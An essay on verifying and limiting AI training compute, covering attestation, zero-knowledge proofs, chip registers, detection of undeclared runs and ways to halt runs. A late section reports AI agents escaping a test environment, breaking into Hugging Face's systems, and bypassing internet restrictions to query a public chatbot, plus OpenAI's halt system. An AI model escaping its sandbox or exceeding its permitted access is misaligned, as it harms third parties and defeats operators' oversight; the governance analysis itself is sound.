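A pass shows that genuine chips ran the stated software on the stated data, as long as nobody has broken the chips' security. The method needs no new chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes secure areas as fast compared with cryptographic proofs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's early version worked within one server but not across several, which is too small a scale for a frontier run that uses thousands of chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support larger jobs.

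The developer may also have the chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them. Nvidia did not claim that its system could resist sophisticated physical tampering. One common type of attack disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unauthorised firmware. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an older secure area in Intel chips, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can sign false records that look genuine.

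Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack its own chips. That is plausible, since such an attack would involve many employees, any of whom could report it. But a government trying to cheat on a treaty would have more expertise than a company and more control over its staff.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

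A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer's software writes the calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to every value in them, including the intermediate results. It then produces a short proof that the values satisfy the equations. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, and its security depends on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker.

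Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues studied low-rank fine-tuning, which takes relatively little compute because the developer adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone. They report that proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving the 68-day Llama run on the same chips would take 186 years. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that the proof takes about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself.

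The proof takes so much computing partly because it has to cover every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software has to handle one layer at a time. Existing systems also convert the model's numbers into a format that suits the proof, so they prove a close approximation of what the chips calculated. This makes them poorly suited to showing exactly what happened in a run.

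Proofs about finished models are further along. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied them to answers from DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, though this took a lot of computation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari says such proofs would cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable at frontier scale.

The "proof of training" in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on test text. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the text, and the developer proves the score. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. The length of the training run does not affect the proving time because the proof does not cover the training. A model trained on 12 trillion tokens could therefore pass as easily as one trained on 10 trillion, so a regulator could not use this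 method to check a compute total.

### The 2026 blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training would be practical if the developer proved only random samples of the run. In their scheme, the developer first publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset, the starting weights and, if required, a maximum number of operations. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. The auditor also attaches a device to the network cables to hash the traffic between machines. Without this device, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for work that never took place.

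The auditor then picks training steps to check. The developer reruns each one from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that a sample of the resulting numbers follows from the committed design, weights and data, and matches the network traffic. It also includes a running total of operations and is invalid if that total exceeds the declared maximum. The auditor never sees the design, but can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

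The auditor checks 4,605 random entries in each large table of numbers. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 1 in 10^20. If only 0.1% are wrong, the auditor needs ten times as many samples for the same confidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that sampling cuts the computation needed to prove a step by a factor of about 80,000.

Checking a compute total takes less work than checking every detail of a run. A larger model would not fit the committed design, and extra steps would create extra network traffic. To catch extra data, the auditor checks whether random batches came from the committed dataset. In the example, one sixth of the 12 trillion tokens would be missing from that dataset, so 26 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one undeclared batch. If the developer had used twice the declared data, seven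 checks would be enough.

The paper's main claims are a training-side overhead of less than 10% and deployment within about 36 months. Only some of the figures behind these claims were measured.

| Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Repeatable training is 1.6–8.2% slower | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Repeatable communication within a machine loses 64–89% of its speed | Measured in separate tests |
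| Hashing adds 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program that does not exist yet |
| Proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Total training-side overhead is about 2–10% | Projected from the figures for repeatable training and hashing |
| A deployable proof of concept takes about 36 months | Projected |

The 2–10% range leaves out the time added by splitting layers across the chips in a machine, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say could be 6–10% per step until someone writes better communication software. A large run could then have an overhead of nearly 20%. The 36-month timeline ends with only a proof of concept, in about mid-2029, and depends on several fields making progress together.

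The paper lists thirteen open problems, of which three matter most for the schedule: making attention repeatable with little overhead, matching the bytes on the network to the numbers in the model, and proving the backward pass of training. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a whole language model, even one with a million parameters, in the number format that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step and say that failure would force them to redesign the system.

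The blueprint does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. Omitting reinforcement learning is a serious gap because the legal totals include it. The paper is a useful research plan, but it falls well short of demonstrating the claim in its title.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Readiness | Hardware needed | Overhead | What the verifier has to trust |
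| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-running | Works in principle, but no secure protocol exists | Logging firmware and a neutral cluster with matching chips | The repeated share of the run (2% in the example), plus storage and pauses | The cluster, the firmware and the difficulty of forging a transcript |
| FlexHEG receipts | Design only for the FLOP counter | A secure processor and enclosure for every accelerator or group of accelerators | Goal of 1–2% of cost, or 5% under regulation | The enclosure, the secure processor and the checks on outside data |
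| Attestation | In commercial use, but unproven for large runs | Recent chips with secure areas | Low compared with cryptographic proofs | The chip maker and the chips' resistance to physical attack |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Small demonstrations, plus an untested blueprint | Existing accelerators; the blueprint adds network devices | About 1,000 times for low-rank fine-tuning; 2–10% projected for the blueprint | The mathematics and, in the blueprint, the network devices and sampling |

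Ansari rates the first three, along with zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, as needing more research and development before regulators could rely on them. Combining re-running with attestation looks most practical for a national regulator that wanted to start soon. Existing chips could sign the hashes of the transcript during training, and a supervised cluster could re-run a few intervals. A determined state could still attack this system, but it would be much harder to cheat than one that relies only on a figure reported by the developer.

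### Why a pass says nothing about other runs

Suppose the example developer owns 100,000 accelerators and used 10,000 of them for the declared run. The run passes every check, so the verifier can be confident that it took place as described. The developer could still have used the other 90,000 accelerators for a much larger undeclared run, or used the same 10,000 for another one the month before.

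Each method starts with a job the developer has chosen to show. A zero-knowledge proof covers the equations the developer submits, and the blueprint's network device monitors only the cables the auditor has attached it to. Attestation can confirm which software a chip ran in its secure area, but the developer can run other software without asking for a signed record. Petrie and colleagues say that FlexHEG could show that no model above a threshold was ever trained on a particular set of devices, but ordinary chips outside that set would produce no receipts.

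Shavit's scheme goes furthest in looking for other runs, because inspectors examine randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to account for what they find. But the inspectors need a complete list of the developer's chips to choose from. Shavit would also exempt some chips from logging, since the firmware can't reliably tell training from work such as climate modelling. The result then applies only to the chips the developer lets the verifier monitor.

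A developer can also leave compute that counts toward the threshold out of its declaration. The example developer could use 2 × 10^24 FLOP in an undeclared run on another cluster to generate private training data, then feed the data into the declared run. The verifier could confirm all 9 × 10^24 FLOP of the declared training, but the total under the Commission's rule would be 1.1 × 10^25. Scher and Thiergart explain that to rule this out, the verifier also has to establish that the developer's remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation.

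## Finding runs that were not declared

Ruling out undeclared runs is much harder than checking a declared one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that a country can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but can't prove in this way that it lacks one. Likewise, a developer can hand over the records of a run that took place, but it has none for a run that never happened.

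According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the verifier has to establish both that nobody used the known clusters for undeclared work and that no large clusters exist that it doesn't know about. Meters and job records can help with the known clusters, but not with a building nobody has found. A cheat will presumably go wherever the checks are weakest, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part.

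### Balancing capacity against declared work

In Harack and colleagues' method, the verifier calculates the most computation a set of chips could have done, then subtracts the declared work it has confirmed. The remainder is the most computation an undeclared run could have used. If that is less than a violation would require, no violation took place on those chips.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s. The verifier wants to know whether the developer used them in the past 90 days to train an undeclared model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

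| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Total available in 90 days | 43.2 |
| Verified training run of 10^25 FLOP, at 40% utilisation | 7.0 |
| Verified work for customers | 30.0 |
| Verified smaller jobs | 3.2 |
| Verified downtime | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.0 |

The verifier should assume that a hidden run was as efficient as it could plausibly be. With 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP would take 2.3 million chip-hours. The developer's 2.0 million unexplained chip-hours are too few for a run of that size, so the developer passes.

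It passes narrowly, even though the verifier has accounted for 95% of the chips' time. A run can also last longer than 90 days, and two such quarters would leave 4.0 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier has to carry unexplained hours forward from one period to the next. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem with violations split between known and hidden clusters. They suggest a stricter limit for each check, such as half the overall limit, so that two small gaps can't add up to a violation.

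The balance works much better for high limits than for low ones. A developer with 200,000 H100s has 432 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the same efficiency, an undeclared run of 10^27 FLOP would use 54% of them and be very hard to miss. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 5%, and a run of 10^25 FLOP only 0.5%. None of the measurements described so far is accurate enough to detect a gap of 0.5%.

Inspectors could narrow the search by setting aside chips that could not take part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. However, developers may find ways to train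 with less communication, which would make this method less reliable.

### Repeated operations and inefficient developers

A verifier with suitable meters could compare declared and measured operations instead of chip-hours, but the meters would count some operations that the declaration leaves out. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and the readings indicate that its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Some of the difference is activation recomputation, which the Commission's rule excludes. That accounts for at most about a third of the declared figure, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the developer repeated the whole forward pass once. The other 1.7 × 10^24 could be work lost in crashes, an error in the readings or part of another run.

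If the verifier routinely allowed 50% for repeated work, a developer that repeated nothing could hide 5 × 10^24 FLOP behind every declared run of this size. If it allowed nothing, honest developers that recompute activations would fail the check. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a maximum ratio of operations performed to operations credited. Where the verifier can re-run samples of the job, it could measure the ratio instead.

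Counting chip-hours avoids this problem but makes the result depend on utilisation. In the example, the verifier credited the declared run with 7.0 million chip-hours because the developer reported 40% utilisation. If the chips achieved 50%, the run took 5.6 million chip-hours, and the developer had 1.4 million left for something else.

Baker and colleagues would credit a declared run only with the hours that an efficient developer would have needed. This stops a developer from hiding an undeclared run by overstating the hours a declared one took, but it leaves an honest, less skilled developer with hours it can't explain. The paper proposes offering such developers technical help, though between rival states that would mean giving away technology. Power readings are also inconclusive. Kimpson and colleagues found that the uncertainty in an energy balance grows with the amount of declared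 work, so an undeclared run is easier to hide in a busy data centre than in an idle one.

### Joining records across cloud providers

Accounting for the use of one company's chips is not enough when a developer rents from several companies. Suppose three cloud providers each host 4 × 10^24 FLOP of the same training effort. Each provider's billing records would put the customer well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Somebody has to add up the three figures, which is possible only if all three providers identify the customer in the same way.

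Cloud providers therefore have to collect more than a customer's name and credit card. As in banking, they would need to find out who owns and controls the customer, since two subsidiaries of one developer could open separate accounts. Only two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include identity checks by cloud providers, while seven include a register of chip locations. This looks like an oversight, because a register shows who owns a rented chip, but the verifier also needs to know who trained a model on it.

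Governments can also require reports of large clusters. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, set the reporting threshold at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s falls just short of that in 16-bit operations, but at 40% utilisation it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for models, in 29 days. The cluster threshold would need to be much lower for these reports to be useful for finding undeclared runs.

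A large run may also appear in the records as many smaller jobs. Checking every small job would be expensive and intrusive, but Harack and colleagues think a random sample would be enough to catch a major attempt to hide a run this way. If one small job in a hundred belonged to a larger run, a verifier that examined 300 jobs would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The verifier would also have to recognise that the job was part of a larger run. One sign would be that the job started from weights produced by another job, which the verifier could detect by comparing hashes.

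### Registers of chips

The total in the balance is only as accurate as the list of chips it is based on. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and update the register when they sell or move them. Inspectors visit the declared sites and use identifiers to check that a random sample of the chips is there. Cameras record any chips leaving the building between visits. This scheme needs no new technology, but it requires access to the buildings, and millions of chips were in use before anyone thought of registering them.

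New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine. If the factories record every chip they produce, the verifier can compare those records with the register to find out whether chips are missing, though this won't show where they are.

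Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Chips could eventually report their own locations by answering timed signals from servers in known places, because a quick answer can't have come from far away. This would depend on keeping each chip's secret key safe, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it was at least two years away.

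A register would also miss chips made in a secret factory. Harack and colleagues argue that a country that invests heavily in known factories has less money and fewer skilled people for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because of its size and complexity.

### The limits of jurisdiction

No single regulator can reach most of the relevant machines. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues put about 75% of data centres outside Europe. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them, so the Commission can demand documents from an American developer. But it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas without American cooperation, and a balance for the developer's European chips would not cover its chips in Texas.

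Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which foreign or international inspectors examine the sites, from indirect verification, in which each country's own regulator examines them and other countries assess the regulator. Governments already verify each other's money laundering controls indirectly, through the Financial Action Task Force. Direct verification gives the verifier better information, but the inspected country will usually prefer indirect verification because it can keep more information private. Indirect verification seems more realistic for the EU and the United States, but it would require an American body with a duty to check training compute, and none exists yet.

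Countries outside an agreement could host chips for a developer inside it. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips concentrated in cooperating countries. They would also expect cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their machines or territory. If an outsider discovered a large run that the host should have noticed but had not reported, that would be evidence of the host's complicity.

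### Looking for hidden sites

By July 2026, when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located 15% of frontier chips. These were all at large sites that Epoch could confirm from public sources, so a government could certainly find more. Epoch had also traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, though often not to a building.

Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving a million unaccounted for. That is a rough guess, and the chips probably have many owners. But a million H100s working together at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in seven hours.

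Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt facility holds about 10,000 H100s and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Rows of cooling towers look out of place on a building that size. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their figure for reliable detection rests on this one analysis.

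The next table shows how long sites of these sizes would take to complete runs of various sizes, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| Site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s (10 megawatts) | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 H100s (1 megawatt) | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100s (0.1 megawatts) | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

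Satellites work fairly well for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small for them to find would need most of a year or more to reach it. At 10^25 FLOP, a site right at the limit of detection needs only a month. Under the strictest treaty proposal, which would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a verifier would have to find sites with 1,000 chips or fewer, which satellites can't reliably detect.

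Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first task to fail as thresholds are lowered. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips work better at lower thresholds because the verifier follows each chip individually, however small the site. Thresholds will probably have to be lowered, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Deliberate concealment also makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

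Good tracking of new chips would limit the problem to chips sold before tracking began. That is a strong reason to start a register early, even if nobody yet plans to use it to enforce a limit.

### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Showing that a developer made no undeclared runs requires far more information than checking one run, because the developer has to account for all its chips, including any used for unreleased products or military work.

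An article in War on the Rocks compares this with arms control. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections, which would also give each side a chance to spy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

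A missile silo is relatively easy to verify because it is large, stays in place and looks like little else. A fermenter is harder because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may reveal a company's trade secrets. The article places AI clusters somewhere in between. They are industrial sites that are easy to spot, but the same chips may do commercial, scientific and intelligence work. Detailed records of their use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI tools would help the verifier find violations in those records, but would also help it extract secrets from them, perhaps years later.

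Harack and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off but argue that its severity depends on how much irrelevant information a check reveals. A check that revealed only whether the country had complied would involve no trade-off. Harack (2026) later argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. To strike a balance, Petrie and colleagues suggest combining private receipts for every job to show that the jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity and that none contributed to a forbidden run.

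Such receipts would remove most of the problem if they worked, but the hardware for them does not exist yet. The *War on the Rocks* article also calls for a way to separate proof of compliance from other information, and considers it conjecture that this could be done securely against a hostile state. Even a series of totals alone might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. This objection is weaker when the verifier is a national regulator, which can already compel companies to disclose trade secrets and punish officials who leak them.

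### Whistleblowers, inspections and layers of evidence

People can reveal a hidden run without any new hardware. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for GPT-4 (287), Llama 3 (529) and Gemini (1,254). Many of them might notice if a large run was missing from their employer's declaration, but only if they could see it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing staff the relevant parts in confidence and having them meet the verifier regularly in person, so that an employer can't easily cut off contact.

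Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US financial regulator, the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. A developer or government could respond by restricting a secret run to a small, carefully chosen team. This will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about the run.

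Inspectors and auditors can look for other inconsistencies. Nuclear inspectors compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. They also suggest checking whether the declared work is plausible. For example, it would be suspicious if an AI company claimed to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Wasil and colleagues suggest also checking customs and financial records, which might show a country importing far more chips than its declared sites could use.

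None of these methods is reliable alone, so most proposals combine several. If three methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run, and their failures were unrelated, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would detect it. But the failures may be related, since a small and loyal team would defeat both whistleblower schemes and staff interviews.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover both declared and undeclared work. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Only the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until research has advanced considerably.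 Much of the early evidence would therefore be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary pause of the cluster only if doubts remain.

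## Stopping a run before it crosses the limit

A declared run gives a verifier much more warning than a hidden one, because the developer knows weeks ahead roughly when the run will reach a given number of operations. For an orderly stop, the developer would declare a budget of operations before training, and the verifier would count operations during the run and warn when the total neared the limit. Unless the developer could explain the count, someone would order a halt, the developer would save the weights, and a regulator or court would review the decision. Nobody has set this up for a compute limit, but OpenAI has built a halt system for safety incidents and paused training twice in 2026.

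### Declaring a budget

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer might know this.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough design, most compute available | Very uncertain |
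| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design, rough size, amount of data | Still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Estimates tested on smaller runs | Methods may change |
| Commitment of resources | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, reserved machines | Little time for the regulator |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements | Late for prevention |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

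They recommend that the developer file when it commits resources, because by then its estimate is reliable but it has not yet used most of the compute. The filing would include the cluster's specifications for each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the estimation method and its assumptions, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable with milestones.

For a hard limit, the longest time a run might take matters most. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (about that of an H100), running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. If the developer expects to train for 26 to 35 days, the total will be between 9 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10^26 would have to insist on a fixed end date.

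It would also have to drop the two-week grace period. If this developer committed its machines two days before training, the EU deadline would fall on day 12 of the run. The model would have passed 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and would be above 4 × 10^25 by the deadline. Under a prohibition, the developer would have to file before training and wait for an answer. A rough notice at the infrastructure stage would give the verifier time to install its meters.

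A developer that trains continuously does not commit to all of its training at once, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. When one company continues training another's model, they would require notice once the combined compute is reasonably certain to pass the threshold. The budget for such a run must include the compute already used to train the model. If that was 4 × 10^25 FLOP, only 6 × 10^25 FLOP remain under a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

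### How far below the limit to stop

The example cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. But the verifier sees only an estimate, and if the true total could be higher by a fraction e, the run has to stop when

estimate = limit / (1 + e)

| The true total may exceed the estimate by | Stop when the estimate reaches | Days of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 28.9 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10^25 | 26.3 |
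| 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 22.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 × 10^25 | 14.5 |

With the 30% error that the Commission accepts, the run must stop on day 22. With a 10% error, it can continue to day 26. The last row uses a factor-of-two error because estimation methods can differ by that much.

A verifier that knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to assume that the chips ran at peak speed. At that speed they would reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days, so a developer running at 40% utilisation has a strong reason to let somebody measure it. The verifier can make the same assumption when readings are missing. If a meter fails for a day, it can add 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the most that the cluster could have done, instead of stopping the run. The developer loses about a day and a half of training from its remaining budget, which gives it good reason to fix the meter.

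A wide margin is hard on developers because the verifier may overestimate compute as well as underestimate it. If the estimate can be off by up to 30% in either direction, the true total at the stopping point lies between 5.4 × 10^25 and 10^26, so the verifier could stop a run that had used little more than half of what the law allowed. With a maximum error of 10%, the true total would be at least 8.2 × 10^25.

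Needlessly stopping the cluster for a day wastes 2.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $7.2 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Actual prices depend on the chip and the contract. Ending the run on day 22 instead of day 26 loses about four days of permitted training, or 9.7 million chip-hours, worth $29 million at the same price.

The developer would therefore lose less by halting for a day to get a better measurement than by accepting the wide margin. It would lose even less if the verifier started with a 30% margin and re-ran samples from the first two weeks while training continued. If the samples supported a smaller error estimate, the verifier could raise the stopping point before the developer reached it.

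The developer also needs to know early that the run will stop at 7.7 × 10^25, rather than finding out on day 21. Training software usually makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and a model stopped before that phase tends to be worse than one trained with the same compute on a schedule planned to end there.

### From a warning to a halt

A warning is useful only if everybody knows what happens when nobody answers it. OpenAI adopted a rule for this in August 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run.

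The procedure failed a month later. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

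OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the affected run for good. Training of the other models resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor marks its number as terminated, and the software rejects all its further requests. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects requests from every job.

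The longest delay between the order and the last output is 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of asking afresh at every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this to zero. For a compute limit the improvement would make no practical difference:

| Cause | Operations on the example cluster | Share of a 10^26 limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 seconds' delay | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.0014% |
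| One hour for an alert and a check | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.14% |
| Two and a half hours, as in September | 3.6 × 10^23 | 0.36% |
| Margin for a 10% error | 9.1 × 10^24 | 9% |
| Margin for a 30% error | 2.3 × 10^25 | 23% |

The margin for a 30% error is about 16,000 times as large as the computation done in 35 seconds. Even the slow manual stop in September would have used less than half a percent of the limit. Speed matters less here than when an agent is breaking into a computer system, because an operation count rises at a steady, predictable rate.

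Control Room also cuts off a job's access to model output, whereas a compute limit would require stopping the training computation itself. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a terminated job's process may keep running even though it can no longer get output from a model. Reinforcement learning would soon run out of new answers to learn from, but pre-training learns from stored text, so blocking model output would presumably leave it running. OpenAI has not published figures on how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

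### Five ways to stop the chips

| Means | Readiness | Who holds the switch | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own halt | Developers already do this | The developer | It delays or ignores the order |
| Suspension by the cloud provider | Technically possible now, if the contract allows it | The cloud provider | It stops unrelated work, or protects a partner |
| Expiring chip licences | Proposed | Whoever signs the licences | Theft or political use of the signing key |
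| Operation caps in hardware | Proposed | Whoever sets the cap | The chip counts the wrong operations |
| Cutting the power | Physically possible now | The site operator or electricity company | It stops everything on the site |

A halt by the developer does the least damage, because its engineers know which job to stop and can save the weights first, but it is also the easiest to fake. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about Anthropic, which announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Only the company has reported the original date and the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* still considers a schedule change likely, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An outsider with power readings could check a halt much more directly, because it is easy to see when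 a cluster of this size goes idle. However, the developer could also move the chips to other permitted work, which the verifier would then have to identify.

A cloud provider can stop the machines even if the customer refuses to stop the run. Its contract would have to specify what triggers a suspension, such as a signed notice from the verifier, and which machines it covers, because suspending the whole account might also take down an unrelated service such as a chatbot. If the developer rents from several providers, each of them needs the notice. This method isn't available when the developer owns the data centre, because there is no cloud provider to suspend the run.

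With expiring licences or operation caps, the chip itself would stop the run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose both, along with hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically when they exceed a threshold. They acknowledge that not all of their mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

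A chip with an expiring licence works only while it holds a valid signed permission, which the licensing body can decline to renew. After a refusal, the chip keeps working until its current licence expires. If chips renew weekly, the example cluster could perform another 2.4 × 10^25 operations in that time, about as much as the margin for a 30% error. Daily licences would reduce this to 3.5 × 10^24, but a failure at the licensing office could stop every chip within a day, including those in hospitals and banks. A government that held the signing key could also threaten to disable another country's data centres, so few countries would accept chips licensed by a rival.

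A licence or cap could instead allow a fixed number of operations. Dividing 10^26 by 100,000 chips gives 10^21 operations each, which would last 29 days at 40% utilisation. This removes the delay but does not tie the cap to a particular run. The developer could move the model to another 100,000 chips when the first group used up its allowance and continue to 2 × 10^26. To prevent this, the count would have to accompany the data, as in the FlexHEG design.

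A simple hardware counter would also count activation recomputation, which the Commission's rule excludes. If the developer repeated every forward pass, the chips would stop after 10^26 operations, although only 7.5 × 10^25 of them count under the rule. The cap would have to be adjustable to correct for this, and also to let regulators revise thresholds quickly as algorithms improve, as Al Ramiah and colleagues want. But if a regulator can change the cap after the chip leaves the factory, an attacker may find a way to change it too.

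Cutting the power stops a run on any chip, whoever made it and whatever software it runs. It also stops the work of every other customer on the site, and a sudden cut loses all training progress since the last saved copy of the weights. A site with its own generators could keep running. These drawbacks make cutting the power a last resort against a developer that has refused every other order.

For a national regulator acting soon, the sensible arrangement is for the developer to halt the run and the cloud provider to confirm that it has stopped. The provider would have authority to suspend the machines if the developer did not comply within about an hour, during which the example cluster would use only 0.14% of the limit.

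### The saved weights and the review

Developers already save copies of the weights throughout a run, so a halt loses little work. If the last copy is an hour old, the developer repeats at most an hour of training after resuming. An order that allows time to save one more copy would avoid even that.

The developer could, though, take the copy to an undeclared cluster and finish the run there, since it holds everything the model has learned. The verifier should at least record a hash of the copy and the total compute used so far, so that any declared run that continues from the copy starts from that total. This would not catch a developer that trained the copy further in secret. A stricter law could require the developer to keep the copy in encrypted storage that can be opened only with the verifier's consent. That would be hard to justify for a model still below the limit, which is legal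 to have and to use.

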